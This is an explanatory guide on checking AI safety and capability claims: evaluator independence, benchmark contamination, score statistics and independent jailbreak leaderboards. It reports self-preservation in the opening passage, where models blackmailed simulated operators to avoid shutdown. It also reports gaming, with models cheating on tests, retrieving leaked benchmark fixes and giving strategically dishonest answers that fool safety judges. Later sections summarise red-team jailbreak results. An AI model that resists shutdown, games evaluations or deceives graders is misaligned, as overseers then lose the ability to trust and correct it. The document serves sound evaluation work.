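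Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse. It found that the reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including drug synthesis and bioweapons. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid shutdown when the scenario gave it a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

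OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models did well at following the developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of these questions and got more of them wrong.

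The companies published results that favoured their rival, which is some reassurance about bias. But each company designed its tests while working on its own models, so the tests may be poorly suited to another company's. A developer that knows its rival is testing its models in return may also soften its findings. The exercise covered behaviour far more than dangerous capabilities, so it can't support or refute a claim about a capability threshold. Both companies had also released newer models by the time they published, including GPT-5 on 7 August.

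Testing rivals' models without their cooperation has since become easier. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test how models behave in simulated situations, and applied it to 14 models from several developers. Outsiders can use it too, but it doesn't provide the relaxed safeguards that made the 2025 exchange unusual.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard of "minimum operating conditions" called AEF-1. Members adopt it voluntarily. SecureBio helped write it, and SecureBio's account of its own practices follows the standard under five headings.

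SecureBio asks for sufficient access and resources. This includes a version of the model as close as possible to the one the company will release, with its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and another version without filters or safety training. SecureBio discloses which configurations it had access to and says publicly if the access was insufficient.

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the costs of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which. To limit conflicts of interest, it never accepts funding that depends on the results, and no developer may have organisational or financial control over its work.

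Under analytic autonomy, the evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and write-up. The developer may read the report before publication to identify confidential business information.

The fourth heading, transparent methods and results, requires enough detail for a reader to interpret the scores. SecureBio lists the tests, the software around the model, the settings, the results and the period of access. If the access was too limited, SecureBio explains how that probably affected its judgement of the risk.

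The last heading covers sensitive information. An evaluator may withhold dangerous biological details or protected intellectual property, but the developer may not remove results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

By this reading, the written terms of METR's agreement on GPT-5.6 fall short, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. Their informal understanding was close to SecureBio's rule, though. The difference would matter only in a serious disagreement, when an evaluator most needs the rule in writing.

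SecureBio also keeps a set of tasks that nobody outside the organisation sees, and checks whether models do unusually well on the tasks it has shared, which could mean the models have seen those tasks before. It bans companies from training on its tests and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't optimise for particular questions. It plans to publish its own reports alongside the companies', to keep developers from taking its findings out of context.

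### Days when evaluators want weeks

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, AEF-1 also states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. But an evaluator can accept less time and disclose it.

Evaluators often get far less than the recommended time. SecureBio had its GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, six weekdays, and had even less time with GPT-6 Astra. METR had Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects this to get worse. Even with 14 days' notice, an evaluator that started the same day would have ten working days, half the recommended time.

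A short deadline affects some tests more than others. An evaluator can run a ready-made set of questions in a day or two. Adapting a harness to a new model, repeating long tasks with large token budgets, and reading the transcripts for shortcuts take longer, and these are the steps that most often raise or overturn a score. When an evaluator with a week finds no dangerous capability, a reader can treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, like a developer's test with a small budget.

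### Ties to AI companies

METR has disclosed several ties to the companies it assesses. It takes no payment for the evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. In a report quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free computing and work with non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs, and some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

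METR is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. These rules limit financial influence better than they limit the influence of friendship or dependence on developers for access. A reader can't measure how much those affect a report, but can look for signs, such as whether the evaluator published anything the developer would have preferred to leave out. METR's results on cheating by GPT-5.6 and its remark about Anthropic's survey both count in its favour.

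Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a different problem, a potential conflict of interest. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would provide the industry's first embedded outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in companies. NPR reports that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Anthropic didn't reply to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also expressed interest in embedded evaluators.

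Critics worry that evaluators who work closely with AI developers become too accommodating. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

The defence of evaluators' contacts with AI companies is that nobody without them could do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, argues that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

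Bloomfield's argument is convincing about careers and acquaintances, but it doesn't justify a financial interest in the company's sales, which nobody needs to understand a model. Accenture's access is still valuable. METR has written that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to internal systems, which embedded evaluators might get. Readers of an Accenture report would want to know whether the evaluators' pay or careers depend on the sales side of the firm, and whether they can publish findings without Anthropic's approval.

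Other arrangements could reduce the dependence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. This would weaken the link between a payment and a particular report, but the companies would still control access. The Forum says outside assessments can "complement and support" the companies' own risk assessments, a more modest role than Kokotajlo has in mind. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications it should require of external evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

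### What evaluators' reports omit

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted crucial context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. Based on interviews and a literature review, they propose that every report include an "audit card" stating who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who can review their work.

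METR's post on GPT-5.6 covers four of the six subjects on this list: the scope, the method, the kind of access and the developer's right of approval. It doesn't give the length of access or mention any review of its conclusions by anyone other than OpenAI. An outsider can use the six subjects as a checklist for any evaluator's report, including one that reaches an unwelcome conclusion about a model.

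Anka Reuel, a co-author of the paper, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI, and that results become less reliable as tests move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents. A perfect audit card wouldn't fix this, but it would let readers see how much the test differed from the use they care about.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July 2026, gives guidance on how to run tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (until recently the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), a group of government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department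 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

The guidance covers automated evaluations, which score each answer without direct human judgement, often with another language model doing the marking. It applies to SecureBio's question sets but not to the conversations SecureBio's biologists had with GPT-5.6. AISI hopes that agreement between the institutes will make results from different evaluators easier to compare. That would help in cases like the cheating rates, where METR and AISI tested the same model in different ways.

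Agreement on reporting has been harder to reach. According to AISI, attendees at an earlier meeting of the network thought report templates could be useful but did not settle how flexible the templates should be. They also left open how much evaluators should reveal about their methods, because a detailed description of a dangerous capability test could help someone reproduce the capability.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises evaluators to state what a test is for and whose use of the model it represents, such as a typical user, a specialist or someone with malicious intent. This matters for reading SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tests with the filters off estimate what an attacker could get after defeating the filters, while the 66% refusal rate describes how the released model responds to someone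 who simply asks.

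## Comparing scores with public leaderboards

Outside evaluators publish detailed reports on a few frontier models. Public leaderboards give less detail, but they cover far more models and anyone can look up a score. Capability leaderboards rank models by their results on tests of general skills such as mathematics, programming and science, while safeguard leaderboards rank them by how well they resist attacks.

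A reader can check a score in a system card against an independent run of the same test on a capability leaderboard. The reader can also check whether a claim that a new model adds little danger is consistent with the model's general progress. For example, if a model has improved a lot at everything except biology, the exception needs an explanation.

### Who ran the test

Agreement between a card and a leaderboard supports the developer's claim only if someone other than the developer produced the leaderboard score. Several leaderboard operators run their own tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on benchmarks including GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). It publishes task definitions very close to the code it ran, and for the tests it runs itself, readers can see the model's answers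 in a log. The ARC Prize Foundation tests models on its own ARC-AGI puzzles. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs a collection of benchmarks and combines the results into an index.

Many public leaderboards repeat figures from system cards and company blogs. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most published scores for frontier models come from the developers, and that independent checks follow weeks to months after release. On release day, a reader will therefore mostly find the developer's own numbers, and has to look again later for independent results.

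Developers also copy scores from each other's reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers took some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. In eight reports, the developers retested the rivals under the same conditions, and eight included an evaluation by a third party.

Copied scores can be out of date. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using OpenAI's figures from March 2023. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that GPT-4 Turbo, the version then available, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan still found Opus slightly better in use, so Anthropic may have been right that Opus was the better model, but its table was weak evidence for that.

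### Matching the two scores

Before comparing a card's score with a leaderboard's, the reader checks that both come from the same test of the same model:

1. Find the benchmark's version. Maintainers remove faulty problems and add new ones, and people often go on using the old name.
2. Find out which problems the testers used, since many benchmarks have a public set and a private one.
3. Compare the harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.
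4. Compare the model versions and reasoning settings. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its "max" setting but ties with its rivals at "xhigh", as Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.
5. Compare the developer's score with the independent one, and work out whether chance could explain the difference.

Small differences in how a benchmark is run can also change the score. Epoch compared four popular software libraries for running benchmarks and found that they use different prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). The same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

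Independent scores are often lower than the developer's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this finding to a 2024 study and adds that developers frequently use non-standard prompts. A lower independent score doesn't show that the developer cheated, because a developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model. The independent score is safer for checking a claim that a model is good at something. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the higher score matters more, whoever produced it, provided that it was obtained without cheating.

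### How much difference chance can make

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of problems. If *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of problems, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 43 problems and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 43), or about 7.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such runs is √2 times as large, about 10.8 points. The runs must therefore differ by 1.96 times that, about 21 points, to rule out chance by the usual 95% standard. If a developer reports 50% and an independent run gives 35%, the difference could be due to chance.

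Larger benchmarks can separate closer scores:

| Number of problems | Standard error at 50% (points) | Difference needed between two runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7.6 | 21 |
| 180 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 290 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 731 | 1.8 | 5 |

The table's figures are conservative because the formula treats each run as a fresh random sample of problems. Two runs of the same benchmark normally use the same problems, which removes some of the variation. A reader who has the answers to each problem, as in Epoch's logs, can count the problems on which the two runs disagree and may be able to establish a smaller difference. Sampling errors also shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%.

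A developer can also make its test for statistical significance too strict. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, dividing the task into five stages. It applied a statistical correction meant for five unrelated tests, which made it harder for each result to count as significant, and reported no significant effect. Chan objects that the stages were parts of one task, and that the combined improvement was significant for people who already had some expertise. A reader who finds "no statistically significant uplift" in a card should therefore check how many comparisons the developer made and what correction it used.

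### o3 and Llama 4

A mismatch from 2025 shows why the matching steps come first. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored roughly 10%, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

The 15-point gap is too large to be chance, since it is about four standard errors if OpenAI used a set of 180 problems and Epoch one of 290. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a different problem set, a stronger harness or more computation. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model and that every version on sale used less computation than the one it had tested. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes an OpenAI employee, Wenda Zhou, who said the company had optimised the released model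 for speed and real-world use. OpenAI's 25% score may have been accurate for a model that customers could not buy.

The benchmark's independence was also in doubt. OpenAI had commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems from Epoch and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's result. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material and that Epoch had kept a separate set private. Epoch later acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not communicated the relationship clearly enough, and promised contributors clearer information about funding and data access.

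In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Meta attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version" in the announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*. Meta had customised that version to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and emoticons.

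The only warning in Meta's sentence was the word "experimental". LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its policies, according to the statement reproduced by Willison (2025). It also added the version that Meta had released, which ranked about 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (TechEDT, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). The leaderboard was independent because LMArena had collected real votes, but LMArena had originally ranked a different model from the one people could download.

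### Leaked answers and broken problems

Two matching scores can both be wrong if the benchmark is faulty. OpenAI's 2026 audits of two coding benchmarks give the best-documented examples.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and must write a fix that passes tests it doesn't see. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

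The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were the hardest for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported it as a share of all tasks. Mistakes like this are a good reason to read an audit itself before using it to dismiss a score.

OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over 15 turns to find out what they remembered about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. Gemini recited one fix, including the line numbers, from the problem's identifier alone. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but the audit does not establish how many points this added to any model's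 score.

A reader can't correct a score without knowing how much flawed tests lowered it and how much leaked answers raised it. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI had a competitive reason to retire the benchmark, because contamination can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-source models. However, OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs built it from private code and public code under restrictive licences to discourage companies from training on it. The best models solved about 23% of the 731 public tasks at first and 80.3% eight months later. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong user objected in a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

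OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents with a human reviewer judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit of the whole set, described on the same LessWrong page after OpenAI's retraction, counted only unsolvable tasks and found that they made up 15% to 24%.

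An honest score could still exceed 70% under OpenAI's estimate, because some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

Models can also look up the answers during the test. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. In 63% of them, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's stored history or from the web, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop far larger than chance would explain if Cursor ran all 731 tasks. Cursor competes with Anthropic in coding models, but the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell by a similar amount.

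Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the model's 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it had to work without them, so it could probably solve about three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix on its own. An outsider who repeats a developer's coding test needs to know whether the model had internet access, because that alone could produce a 14-point gap between their scores.

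Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Removing the benchmark altered the order of the models, although the models had not changed. A reader who compares an index's scores from two dates has to check that it included the same benchmarks on both.

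In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. He says each should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is particularly useful for checking a card, because a model that drops much further than its rivals on the clean subset probably benefited more from the faults. Epoch has started publishing reviews of benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so readers can also look up whether it rates a benchmark as verified or flawed.

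### General progress and dangerous capability

Developers usually test for the most dangerous capabilities with private questions, so many threshold claims can't be compared with a score on a public leaderboard. The reader can still check whether the claim fits the model's general improvement. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* is convenient for this because it combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a fault in any single test affects it less.

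Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single common factor explains 74.5% of the variation across benchmarks, or 59.6% after an adjustment. A large general improvement is therefore a reason to expect dangerous skills to improve too.

The expectation is imprecise, though, even between two ordinary benchmarks. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* fitted a line to the scores of 34 models:

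GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified should score about 87% on GPQA Diamond, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 71% to 100%. Predictions of virology or hacking ability from general scores are likely to be at least as rough, because laboratory troubleshooting and network attacks differ more from these two tests than the tests differ from each other.

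Biology and cyber results for GPT-5.6 Sol support this. The model scores 162 on the Epoch index, but no single number could have predicted its mixed results. It did better than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's World-Class Bio and in AISI's simulated network attack, but no better on ReproBAIT or in the severity of the vulnerabilities it found for Irregular.

A model can be strong in one field and ordinary in another. GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks these scores down by field. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering, which is more relevant to a claim about cyberattacks, it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

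A high index score doesn't show that a model can do a whole job. Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Planning and carrying out an attack is also a long task, so readers should be equally careful about inferring danger from the index.

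The index is most useful for finding claims that need more scrutiny, such as a report of flat danger scores despite a large general gain, as with o3's virology result. A small general gain makes a claim of little added danger more plausible, but the developer may have trained the model specifically in biology or cybersecurity, which would barely change its score on a broad index.

### Evaluation Cards

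Finding out who ran each test takes a long time when scores are scattered across dozens of sites. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that gathers them. In June 2026 it contained 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The tool labels each result as first-party (produced by the developer) or third-party, and shows whether the source gives enough detail to repeat the test.

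In the collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party, which confirms that scores are rarely checked. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% on Artificial Analysis, a gap too large to be due to chance.

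Developers also document their tests less well than outsiders do. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which both had reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the third parties supplied only 16.6% of them on average.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* suggests a short routine for readers without technical training. They open the model's page, note the share of results with full documentation, and check who reported what in each category and which risks have no reported results. They also record the date of the data, because the collection changes. The coalition, which runs the project, stresses that the tool does not certify any model as safe and that a blank means only that the collection has no reported result.

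Some of the gaps come from the tool's own coverage. It lists FrontierMath as a benchmark on which only OpenAI has reported a score for GPT-5, but Epoch runs FrontierMath itself, so the collection may lack Epoch's result. Model names can also be hard to match. One of the largest disagreements is for Llama 3.2 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, where one organisation reports 20.9% and another reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

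The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a benchmark with 43 problems, three extra correct answers are enough to exceed it. There is no separate field for contamination, so a leaked benchmark can look well documented. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could wrongly present complete documentation as proof of a good test.

The tool's main limitation for checking safety claims is that it collects only published scores. Safety benchmarks do well on independence, since only 0.8% of their results come from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. But a developer usually bases a claim such as "below CB-2" on private tests with the safeguards off, and the tool can include those results only if the developer or an evaluator releases them.

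## Checking safeguard claims against independent red-teaming

Anyone with an API account can attack a model's safeguards and count how often they fail, but comparing that count with the number a developer reports in its system card is harder.

Cards mostly report how well safeguards work as attack success rates or refusal rates, the share of harmful requests the model declines. A refusal rate of 97% on 500 harmful prompts means the model answered 15 of them. If the testers asked each question once, in plain words, the 97% applies to people who ask directly and stop at the first refusal. Someone who rewords the question twenty times may get an answer much more often. The same caution applies to OpenAI's refusal figures for GPT-6 Astra.

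A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard, which uses 1,010 prompts written by experts, therefore gives each model separate scores for its tendency to produce potentially harmful content and for how often it refuses harmless requests. A model card that reports only refusals of harmful requests leaves out how often the safeguard blocks harmless ones.

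### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them about which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both tests measure it validly. A typical mistake is to give one attack many tries at each request, count the request as a success if any try works, and compare the resulting rate with that of an attack given only one try.

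An outsider can mistakenly treat a system card's results as comparable to an independent test's when the two tests differ. They may use different requests, as OpenAI's and SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol did. The attacker's effort may also differ, ranging from one plain question to weeks of work by a specialist who adapts to the model's answers.

As in capability tests, the measured attack success rate depends on the number of attempts allowed. For the same safeguard, one tester could report 2% by counting single attempts, and another could report 33% by counting any success in 20 tries.

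Someone also has to decide which answers count as harmful, and when there are thousands of them, the judge is usually another language model. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that these judges can be unreliable because some models give answers that look harmful but are wrong or useless.

Any comparison with a card also has to match its filters and reasoning effort. An outsider who uses the API may not encounter filters that exist only in the chat app, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to break.

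*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is one, the most useful outside tests attack several companies' models in the same way.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published such a test in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 1,500 attacks against each of four flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. They assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

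The attacks were tested on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests were openly harmful. The other half asked for technical details with no stated purpose, and outside experts reviewed them to make sure the information had little legitimate use.

An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. They tried attacks that worked on at least half of those on 24 more requests, and ran the ones that again worked on at least half on all 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen about 97% of the time, so the screening probably discarded few good attacks.

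| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46.2% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains, although the expert had not tailored them to any model.

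FAR.AI also tested some earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. In biology, ten of the expert's attacks were universal on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

The dollar figures are rough. The average costs in the table are the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By that kind of estimate, FAR.AI's post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak, checking it on about a hundred requests and allowing for near-duplicates among the attacks. Their estimates are $206 for Grok in cyber and $581 for Gemini. Without the cheap first screen, the Gemini figure rises to about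 $6,200.

The models ranked in the same order at every setting tested. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting the cost of a real attack.

### What the judge missed

Three automated graders, all using GPT-5.4-mini, had to agree before a jailbreak attempt counted as a success. To check them, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand, and reviewers rechecked every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts. The automated grading missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers.

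These misses matter because an attack must clear the 75% bar to count as universal. If they were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, even an attack that always worked would score about 67%. The misses can't be spread quite evenly, since ten attacks cleared the bar in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, Grok 4.5's zero in biology is weaker evidence of a good safeguard than it looks.

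Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect the ranking because the judge's error rates were similar across models. But they could measure the miss rate only for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The 200 answers they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks for the judge to miss. That is some reassurance about those two models, but neither is among the four in the table.

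### The rule of three

Finding no universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. The rule of three gives the highest success rate reasonably compatible with finding none.

Suppose that a share *p* of all possible attacks would work, and that a tester draws *n* of them independently. Each attack fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

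(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If 1,500 independent attacks all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. That figure doesn't quite apply to FAR.AI's test, because only 1,000 of its attacks were drawn at random. The limit for those is 0.3%. The other 500 reflect one person's judgement. If they were a fair sample of what that person would write under the same rules, the limit for such attacks would be 0.6%.

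FAR.AI's building blocks can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. If 0.3% of these were universal on Claude Fable 5, there would be more than 300,000 universal attacks, and an attacker would need only one. A search of this size would still have a 5% chance of finding none.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same rule. Every combination of model and domain without a universal jailbreak gets this number, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it can't show which of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol has better safeguards. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, but the rule only gives a minimum for the average cost. If 0.3% of the attacks worked, about one attacker in four would find a working one within 100 tries.

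The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way, and a determined expert doesn't choose attacks at random. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's attacks were universal about 26 times as often as the random ones. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, which are resource-intensive but can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team, which tests safeguards with most of the leading developers, had succeeded against every frontier model, although the work had become much harder. The talk dates from around the release of GPT-5, so it doesn't cover the safeguards FAR.AI tested, but it is a good reason not to assume that no attacks exist when testers find none.

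### Comparing the results with the cards

OpenAI's clearest safeguard claim for GPT-5.6 Sol is that its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits with strong cyber safeguards. But GPT-5.5 had none either, so the test can't measure the difference between the two models or confirm the tenfold improvement.

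FAR.AI's finding of zero universal jailbreaks is also compatible with both safeguard figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in biology, 94.3% in OpenAI's test and 66% in SecureBio's. A model could give harmful answers to a third of the requests under every attack and still have no universal jailbreak, because no attack would reach the 75% threshold. FAR.AI's test can therefore show that attackers lack a universal jailbreak, but not that the model never gives a dangerous answer.

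Anthropic says it added expanded biological safeguards to Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI's result supports the claim that they work against common attacks through the API. A different test, from the security company F5, provides some further support. In *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), an August update of the company's own ranking, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Neither test covers an attacker who spends weeks on one model.

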